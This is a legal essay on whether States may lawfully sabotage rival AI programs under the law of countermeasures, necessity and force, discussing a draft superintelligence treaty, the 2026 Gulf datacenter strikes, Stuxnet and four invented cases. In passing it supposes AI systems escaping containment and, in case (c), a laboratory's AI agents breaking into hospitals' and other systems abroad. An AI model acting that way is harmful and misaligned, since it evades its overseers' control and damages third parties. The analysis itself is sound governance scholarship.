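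Finally, a State that is racing to build superintelligence itself has probably contributed to the danger it fears. Hungary's plea failed partly because it had helped to bring about the situation it complained of. Only a substantial contribution bars the plea, so a small country with no advanced AI industry could avoid this obstacle, but the countries most capable of sabotaging a leading laboratory probably could not.

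A State whose plea of necessity succeeds may still have to pay compensation. Hungary accepted that necessity would not free it from compensating Czechoslovakia. A government that believed it was preventing a catastrophe might consider the compensation very small by comparison.

### How a treaty limit would supply the missing wrong

General law has no rule against building a very capable AI system, and the simplest way to create such a rule is by treaty. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, have written a full draft. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

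The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Parties would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at realistic speeds, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

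Under rules like these, a State would commit a wrong by exceeding the limit or hiding a cluster, whether or not anyone was ever hurt. The other parties could demand that it stop the run and declare the chips, and they would no longer have to show that its program was likely to cause a disaster. If inspectors could examine the records, the parties could also prove the breach, which is far easier than proving what a future system would do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that States can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that others can verify and audit.

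The draft's parties would also recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere threatens all of them, which would help each of them claim under Article 42 to be injured by a secret training run. The same passage describes the development of superintelligence as a threat "to the life of all people", which would help show that a breach was grave.

But a computing limit is only a rough guide to danger. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the rule even if the model only translates poetry, and a new method might produce a dangerous model below the limit, so Scher and colleagues expect to revise the thresholds. If the treaty had no enforcement provisions, a party responding to such a breach would still be subject to Article 51, and it would have suffered little apart from the breach itself.

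### Protective Actions

The draft has its own enforcement provision instead of leaving enforcement to Article 51. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that somebody is carrying out, or "imminently intends" to carry out, prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. These actions may include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and must be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities". The draft therefore measures the response by what prevention requires, and does not mention injury. It also lets a party act before the breach, which the general bar on anticipatory countermeasures would forbid.

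In exchange, the acting party must accept several restrictions. Protective Actions are a last resort, and outside emergencies the party must first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use Protective Actions to seize territory or change a government. At the start, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, and sets out the conditions that, once met, require it to stop.

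One of the better objections to covert sabotage is that the target may not know who is responsible or what it must do to end the pressure. It would learn both from the public statement. But the draft sets no deadline for the statement, and it would be less reassuring if the party delayed it for months on security grounds.

An Executive Council would review each action afterwards. If it found an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, the Council could require more monitoring of the party responsible, make that party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the parties.

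This is more scrutiny than countermeasures usually receive, and it could come much faster than a court ruling. A party that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, and Scher and colleagues hope that others would wait for a ruling before acting. But the Council's first members would be the United States and China, so if one sabotaged the other, both would sit on the body reviewing the operation. Neither State seems likely to vote to condemn itself, though a review might still expose weak evidence.

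### What the treaty could not change

Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows for special arrangements of this kind, because the Articles do not apply to the extent that special rules of international law govern the matter. *State Responsibility* says that a "tailor-made" system in a treaty will generally prevail over the general rules where they conflict. The WTO's procedure for retaliation is one such system. Two parties to an AI treaty could replace Article 51's comparison with a rule about prevention, at least for sabotage that does not involve force. One could also see the treaty as advance consent, since a State can consent to conduct that would otherwise wrong it, though only within the limits it has accepted.

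The draft treaty would allow Protective Actions against States that have not joined it, although treaties do not create obligations for non-parties without their consent. A non-party that trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would not breach the treaty, and a party that sabotaged the training would need an excuse under general international law. The parties' undertaking not to retaliate for one another's Protective Actions would not bind the non-party either.

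Scher and colleagues think governments would have an incentive to join the treaty because members could keep their chips without facing a "protective response". Relying on this incentive is dangerous, since the law of treaties would void a government's consent if it signed because others had unlawfully threatened to bomb its datacenters.

A treaty also cannot remove the Charter's ban on force. Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties, and a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm (a rule from which States may not depart even by agreement) is void. Consent does matter to the use of force, since States can invite foreign troops onto their territory. But a general promise made years earlier is a poor substitute for consent when the government is trying to stop the attack.

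Article XII tries to solve this by invoking self-defence. It says that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". But much of what it describes is preventive in Deeks's terms, because a country can train a prohibited model without intending to attack anybody. The parties can declare that they regard such training as a threat to them all, but their declaration does not make it an armed attack.

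The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are also mixed. They include UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. The Security Council had authority to impose the sanctions. The other examples show that States sometimes use sabotage and force to stop weapons programs, but not that they were legally entitled to do so.

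The Security Council could fill much of this gap. It can bind UN members that have not joined a treaty, and it can authorise force against a threat to peace without waiting for an attack. If the United States and China agreed on a treaty, that would already remove two of the five possible vetoes. Council authorisation would be a far safer legal basis than treating every prohibited training run as grounds for self-defence.

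### Can Article 51 borrow any of this?

The best argument for borrowing is consistency. Countermeasures are supposed to be the milder remedy, so it would be strange if a State could bomb an airfield to stop an attack that is minutes away, but had to wait for actual damage before it could disable a few servers without force. Deeks expects that new cyber tools may allow States to act below the level of force and avoid the debate about self-defence. If States are going to do this anyway, it may be better for the legal test to take the danger into account.

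The best argument against extending these rules to countermeasures is that each lets a State consider future harm only under conditions that the law of countermeasures does not impose. Self-defence requires an armed attack that has occurred or is imminent. Necessity requires a clearly established peril and no other way to avert it. The draft treaty requires the parties' agreement, a public statement and a review. A State that can satisfy Article 25 on necessity does not need to stretch Article 51 on proportionality. If it cannot, counting future harm under Article 51 without similar conditions would let it avoid the ones it failed to meet.

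A State facing an imminent armed attack may disable servers instead of dropping bombs and justify this as self-defence too, so the airfield example does not really reveal a gap either. The supposed gap appears only when no such attack is near, which is when the State's forecast is least reliable. The countermeasures rule in Article 51 also refers to injury "suffered", while the rules on self-defence and necessity do not use that word.

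The objection is stronger, so none of these standards can become the measure of injury under Article 51. A tribunal could still borrow a more modest rule from necessity: when considering how grave a breach was, it could count a future danger only if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established it. The tribunal would then give some weight to a rival's concealment of a system that had already escaped twice, and very little to a general fear of superintelligence. States that want to measure their responses against the catastrophe itself would have to agree on that in a treaty, and even then could do so only for measures short of force.

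## Weighing acts of sabotage against an AI program

A State that plans to disable a datacenter can usually estimate the damage far better than the catastrophe it fears, because datacenters have owners, customers and running costs. Under Article 51, it must compare that damage with the injury it has suffered. Article 50 rules out some responses even if they are proportionate.

### What to count

The largest loss usually falls on the target State and its laboratories. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives estimates for Project Rainier, an Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana with the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. Assuming an hour on one processor is worth $2, taking the whole site offline costs about $23 million a day. Replacing the processors at the 2025 price of an Nvidia H100, about $31,000 each, would cost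 nearly $15 billion. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether the operators can switch the site back on.

A laboratory in a race also loses time, and that loss is harder to value. The acting State presumably chose sabotage because it thought the delay would matter, so a tribunal could fairly treat a three-week delay as a serious loss even if the State argues that it was trivial.

The target also loses some of its freedom to develop technology. No treaty gives States a general right to build AI systems, but a State may generally do on its own territory whatever no rule forbids. The rule against intervention also protects a State's choice of economic policy. Article 50 does not list that rule among the obligations that countermeasures must not affect, so an intervention may be excused as a countermeasure, but the lost freedom still counts among the "rights in question". That freedom weighs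 less if the State has promised in a treaty to limit its training runs.

Private companies own most of the machines. The Commission accepts in *Countermeasures* that companies may lose business or even go bankrupt when a State suspends a trade agreement, and that nobody can avoid such effects entirely. Companies without rights of their own in the matter cannot complain, though their losses still count as effects of the countermeasure. Assessing an attack on a datacenter without considering the company that runs it would make little sense. But a tribunal should not count the same loss twice, once for the company and again for the national economy.

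### The outages in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that came down near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial datacenters. Four days later, Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two datacenters in Tehran.

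Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers were acts of war, not countermeasures. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that Iran was in an armed conflict with both Gulf States it struck, so the law of armed conflict governed the strikes. But the resulting outages show how damage to a few buildings can affect people who have nothing to do with a dispute.

In the Emirates, people could not use banking and food-delivery apps that relied on Amazon's cloud. Amazon urged customers to back up their data in other regions, and on 11 March the Emirati sites were still not working normally. Moffet and Travers warn that hospitals, water supplies and aid agencies may also depend on datacenters, although the outages they report were at banks. They also mention a 2021 fire at an OVHcloud datacenter in Strasbourg, which took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

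This evidence may overstate the spillover from sabotage. A State could interrupt computing without damaging anything, whereas drones start fires. Amazon's cloud also serves many businesses, while a site that only trains AI models may have few outside customers. The acting State would need to check who uses the site beforehand, which may be difficult. Losses in other countries count too, and UNIDIR points out that cloud companies move work freely across borders, so machines in one country may be serving customers in several others.

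After the Gulf outages, a government could hardly claim it didn't foresee that disabling a commercial datacenter might cut people off from their banks. Deeks reports in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures* that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* suggests a tribunal would consider which effects on connected systems were foreseeable. Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, thinks a State may have to find out in advance what else depends on its target. He explains in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations* (2014) that how much care the State owes depends partly on how severe its injury is, what further damage a delay would cause, and how capable it is. A State whose only injury is a missed safety report would therefore have time to investigate.

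### Limits that no danger can lift

Under Article 50, countermeasures may not affect the ban on force or obligations that protect fundamental human rights. The article has no exception for a severe injury, let alone a feared one. A government that expected a rival's AI program to kill everyone still could not lawfully bomb it as a countermeasure. It would need a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's authority. It could not rely on necessity either, because Article 26 prevents any such plea from excusing the breach of a peremptory norm, and Dias describes the ban on force as one.

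The ban also covers threats of force. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal found that Suriname had threatened Guyana with force, and rejected Suriname's argument that this was a lawful countermeasure. About a month after the Gulf strikes, Iran threatened the Stargate project's $30 billion datacenter in the Emirates but did not attack it. Outside a war, a government that made such a threat to stop a rival's training run could not defend the threat as a countermeasure, even if it never intended to carry it out.

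A minority of lawyers would allow limited forcible countermeasures. Schmitt traces this view to Judge Simma's separate opinion in *Oil Platforms* (2003), which suggested that a State could defend itself in a strictly limited way against hostile military action too minor to be an armed attack. Even if Simma was right, a State that fears an AI program would gain little from this view, because training a model is not hostile military action.

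The limit protecting fundamental human rights is less precise because the Commission did not define "fundamental". Lawyers generally agree that it covers the right to life and the bans on torture, slavery and racial discrimination. Dias thinks the label matters less than whether the countermeasure would violate any human rights obligation that binds the State taking it. She expects cyber countermeasures to affect privacy and freedom of expression most often, but notes that an operation against a hospital's systems could threaten life and health. The Commission also cites a UN committee's distinction between pressuring a country's leaders and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people.

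This protection may have a gap, because human rights treaties often cover only people within a State's jurisdiction, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes people abroad whom a State affects remotely. A government that disabled a foreign hospital could therefore argue that its treaty obligations did not apply there. That argument would not help much if patients died, since Schmitt counts a cyber operation that kills or injures people as a use of force. The gap matters more for privacy, for example if the operation exposed or erased the records of a datacenter's ordinary users. Their losses would still count under Article 51.

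Article 50 also protects diplomatic archives and documents. An embassy may keep files on a commercial cloud, so a State that wiped a shared datacenter could breach this rule without knowing the files were there.

### Stuxnet and the meaning of force

Countermeasures cannot lawfully involve force, so it matters which cyber operations count as force. The usual example is the Stuxnet worm, which physically damaged more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without any bombing.

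The first *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, according to The Washington Times (2013), but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. Under the manual's minimum standard, quoted by SecurityWeek, any cyber operation that harms people or damages objects is a use of force. Schmitt makes an exception for negligible damage, while Dias thinks even minimal force is unlawful.

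Governments have said much less. Corn and Jensen note in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that no State has claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force. This weakens the experts' position somewhat, since customary law depends on what States do and say. But governments may have political reasons for staying silent about sabotage, and none has an obvious interest in announcing that other States may sabotage its equipment.

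In the experts' view, sabotage that ruins processors or cooling equipment is force, as Stuxnet was. Switching off a cluster for a few days without damaging it is probably not force, unless the consequences are severe. Deleting a trained model is harder to classify because the machines still work afterwards, but their owner may have lost something that cost a billion dollars.

In 2014 Schmitt considered it unsettled how far operations that cause no physical damage or injury can count as force. The manual's experts listed factors that States would probably consider, including how direct, invasive and measurable the effects are and whether the operation has a military character. Deleting a model would be direct, invasive and easy to measure. One national position in *Use of force*, a collection by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, mentions damage to a State's "objects, critical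 infrastructure and/or functioning". Under that wording, deleting a model on which a government relied could be force even if no processor was damaged.

The classification also affects how the target may respond. If the sabotage is an armed attack, the target may defend itself with force. The International Court of Justice holds that some uses of force are too minor to be armed attacks, which leaves the victim only non-forcible responses. The United States rejects this distinction, so it would probably claim a right to use force in response to something like Stuxnet. A State that intends only a strong countermeasure could therefore give the target a plausible legal case for war.

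### Four invented cases

These principles are easier to assess in particular cases. Suppose that a State is considering four responses to another State's AI program:

- **Suspension:** it stops sharing research that it promised under a separate science agreement.
- **Freeze:** it blocks $50 million of the other government's money in its banks.
- **Interruption:** it takes one training cluster offline for three days, then restores it with nothing lost.
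- **Destruction:** it deletes the only copies of a trained model that cost $1 billion, or ruins the hardware.

The cluster is a tenth the size of Project Rainier, so at $2 per processor-hour the interruption costs about $7 million. The freeze costs the other government much less than $50 million, because that government still owns the money. At 5 per cent interest, it loses $2.5 million a year, and possibly more if it needs the cash for urgent payments.

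Suppose also that no court is dealing with the dispute and that, wherever there is a breach, the responding State is an injured State, can prove the breach, has demanded compliance and has offered to negotiate. The table gives the likely result and, in brackets, how confident one can be in it. These results are judgements, since no tribunal has decided a similar case.

| Case | Suspension | Freeze | Interruption | Destruction |
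|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Careful program, no breach | Not a countermeasure (very high) | Not a countermeasure (very high) | Not a countermeasure (very high) | Not a countermeasure (very high) |
| (b) Missing risk assessment | Lawful (high) | Probably lawful if brief (moderate) | Probably unlawful (low) | Unlawful (high) |
| (c) Break-ins that the State knowingly tolerates | Lawful (high) | Lawful (fairly high) | Probably lawful if confined to the source (moderate) | Hardware: unlawful (high). Models: probably unlawful (fairly high) |
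| (d) Training above a treaty limit | Lawful (high) | Probably lawful (moderate) | Probably lawful (low) | Hardware: unlawful (high). Models: probably unlawful (low) |

### (a) A careful program

In the first case, the target State supervises its laboratories, has assessed the risks and has broken no treaty. Its neighbour still fears that the program will succeed. No wrongful act has injured the neighbour, so none of the four responses can be a countermeasure. A deterrent purpose would not make them countermeasures either, since Schmitt notes that States may not use countermeasures for deterrence.

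Some of the responses may be lawful for another reason. The neighbour can stop sharing research if the science agreement allows it to withdraw. The interruption might need no excuse under Corn and Jensen's view of cyber sabotage, but it would need one under France's. Freezing the government's money would normally violate the immunity of State property. Ruining the hardware would be a use of force, and deleting the model might be one too, and would at least be very hard to defend.

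If the neighbour goes ahead with the sabotage and breaches an obligation in doing so, the careful State becomes the injured State. It could measure its injury fairly easily by the cost of the lost computing or the destroyed model.

### (b) A missing risk assessment

In the second case, a treaty requires a State to assess a dangerous system and share the results before training starts, but the State starts training without an assessment. Nothing escapes and nobody is hurt, so the injury is the missing information and the exposure to an unmeasured risk.

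Suspension is easy to defend because the injured State is withholding research from a State that is withholding safety information. The injured State must resume sharing once it receives the assessment. Any arbitration clause in the science agreement that covers the dispute remains in force, because Article 50 does not let a State suspend a dispute procedure as a countermeasure.

Judging the freeze means weighing the temporary loss of $50 million against an injury that has no price. A month's freeze costs the other government about $200,000 in interest, which seems modest pressure for a continuing breach of a safety rule. Freezing the money for years, or freezing far more money, would be harder to justify. Confiscation would be harder still to justify, since Dias warns that irreversible measures could easily amount to punishment.

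The interruption is harder to judge. The injured State can argue that the treaty requires the assessment before the training, so the cluster should not have been running and a pause only restores the agreed order. The responsible State would reply that the treaty gave its neighbour a right to an assessment, not a veto, which is roughly how the International Court of Justice treated the Uruguayan pulp mill. The responsible State would add that $7 million of lost computing is a large loss to impose over a late document. It probably has the better argument, but good evidence of danger could change the result. If the system had already broken out of its containment twice, the breach would be more serious and a three-day pause much easier to defend.

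Destruction is clearly excessive. The injured State would inflict a loss of $1 billion or more because it had not received an assessment, and it could not undo the damage if a later assessment found the system harmless. Showing that nothing milder had worked would not make destruction proportionate.

### (c) Break-ins that a government tolerates

The third case resembles the AI break-ins of 2026, except that the government knows about the break-ins and refuses to act. Over six weeks, a private laboratory's agents repeatedly enter systems in a neighbouring State, including those of two hospitals, and cause $40 million of damage. The neighbour sends the government its records after the first incident and again after the third. The government could order the laboratory to stop but does not.

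This is a much better case for countermeasures, because the neighbour has suffered damage and more is likely. The neighbour does not have to show that the government controlled the agents, because the wrong is the government's own failure to stop them.

Suspending the science agreement is a mild response to this kind of damage. The freeze is also much less severe than the injury, and the neighbour can use it to press for compensation even after the break-ins stop. The neighbour should freeze the government's money rather than the laboratory's, because a foreign laboratory may have its own treaty rights as an investor.

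An interruption would make the most sense if it affected only the machines from which the agents operate. The interruption costs $7 million, compared with $40 million of damage, and may stop the next break-in. Dias accepts that disabling the source of an unlawful operation can affect privately owned equipment. The comparison depends on what else runs on those machines. If the cluster also handles payments for banks in a third country, a three-day outage there could cause more harm than the agents did.

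The neighbour must also identify the right machines. Schmitt thinks a countermeasure is still lawful if it was based on a reasonable mistake about who launched an operation, or from where. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a State acts at its own risk, so it would be unwise to rely on Schmitt's position.

Destroying the hardware would be a use of force. Deleting the laboratory's only copies of the model would stop the agents, but it would cost 25 times as much as the damage they did, and the neighbour could achieve much the same for now by interrupting them. The neighbour needs no excuse to remove the agents from its own networks, because doing so breaches no obligation to the other State. If the neighbour could end only the running copies of the model, and the laboratory still had the model in storage, the effect would be closer to interruption than to destruction.

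### (d) Training above a treaty limit

In the fourth case, a treaty caps the computing that any party may use to train a model, as the draft agreement for a halt to superintelligence does, but it has no enforcement provisions of its own. Inspectors prove that one party has secretly used ten times the permitted amount. Nobody has been hurt, but the breach is deliberate and undermines the other parties' reason for respecting the cap.

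If an injured party responds to a violation by also ignoring the cap, it may wrong all the parties that have kept to the treaty, and it would add a second dangerous training run to the first. Suspending a separate science agreement with the violator avoids both problems. A material breach can also entitle other parties to suspend a treaty under the law of treaties, whose rules are separate from those on countermeasures.

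The freeze is easier to justify here than for the missing assessment. The money lost must be weighed mainly against the importance of the cap, and the Air Services tribunal accepted that a question of principle can give a small injury more weight. This conclusion is only moderately certain because the treaty may be new and have few parties.

The interruption has an advantage here that it lacks in the other cases, because the violator gave up its freedom to train above the cap when it joined the treaty. A pause confined to the excess training therefore takes away nothing that the violator was entitled to do. This is a good argument, but Hungary's consent to a joint diversion of the Danube did not make Czechoslovakia's unilateral diversion lawful. A tribunal could likewise hold that a State that accepts a limit on training does not allow other parties to enforce it inside its datacenters. The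 pause would also become harder to defend if the injured State repeated it every week, because Article 51 covers the combined effect.

If the training is finished, it is too late to interrupt it, and the injured State may want to delete the model. Of the four cases, this is the one where deletion is easiest to justify. If the treaty bans possessing such a model as well as training it, the violator already has a duty to the other parties to delete it, and the injured State would only be doing what the violator should have done. If the treaty bans only the training, this argument is much weaker.

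Even the stronger version has serious problems. Deletion might itself be a use of force, and it is permanent. Deeks reports that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts disagreed about how strictly States must prefer reversible measures. Some thought it enough to choose a feasible reversible option, while others wanted States to choose the most easily reversed one. Deletion meets neither standard if the injured State could instead have frozen assets or blocked access to the model until inspectors dealt with it. If no such option would work, the reversibility requirement is less of an obstacle, but the injured State would still have to show that destroying a model worth $1 billion was commensurate with a breach that had not yet hurt anyone.

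Ruining the processors remains unlawful however far the training exceeded the cap. It counts as force in the Tallinn experts' view, and it would also destroy equipment that the violator could lawfully use for smaller models. Parties that want the power to delete a prohibited model should write that power into the treaty and specify who decides that the model is prohibited and who deletes it.
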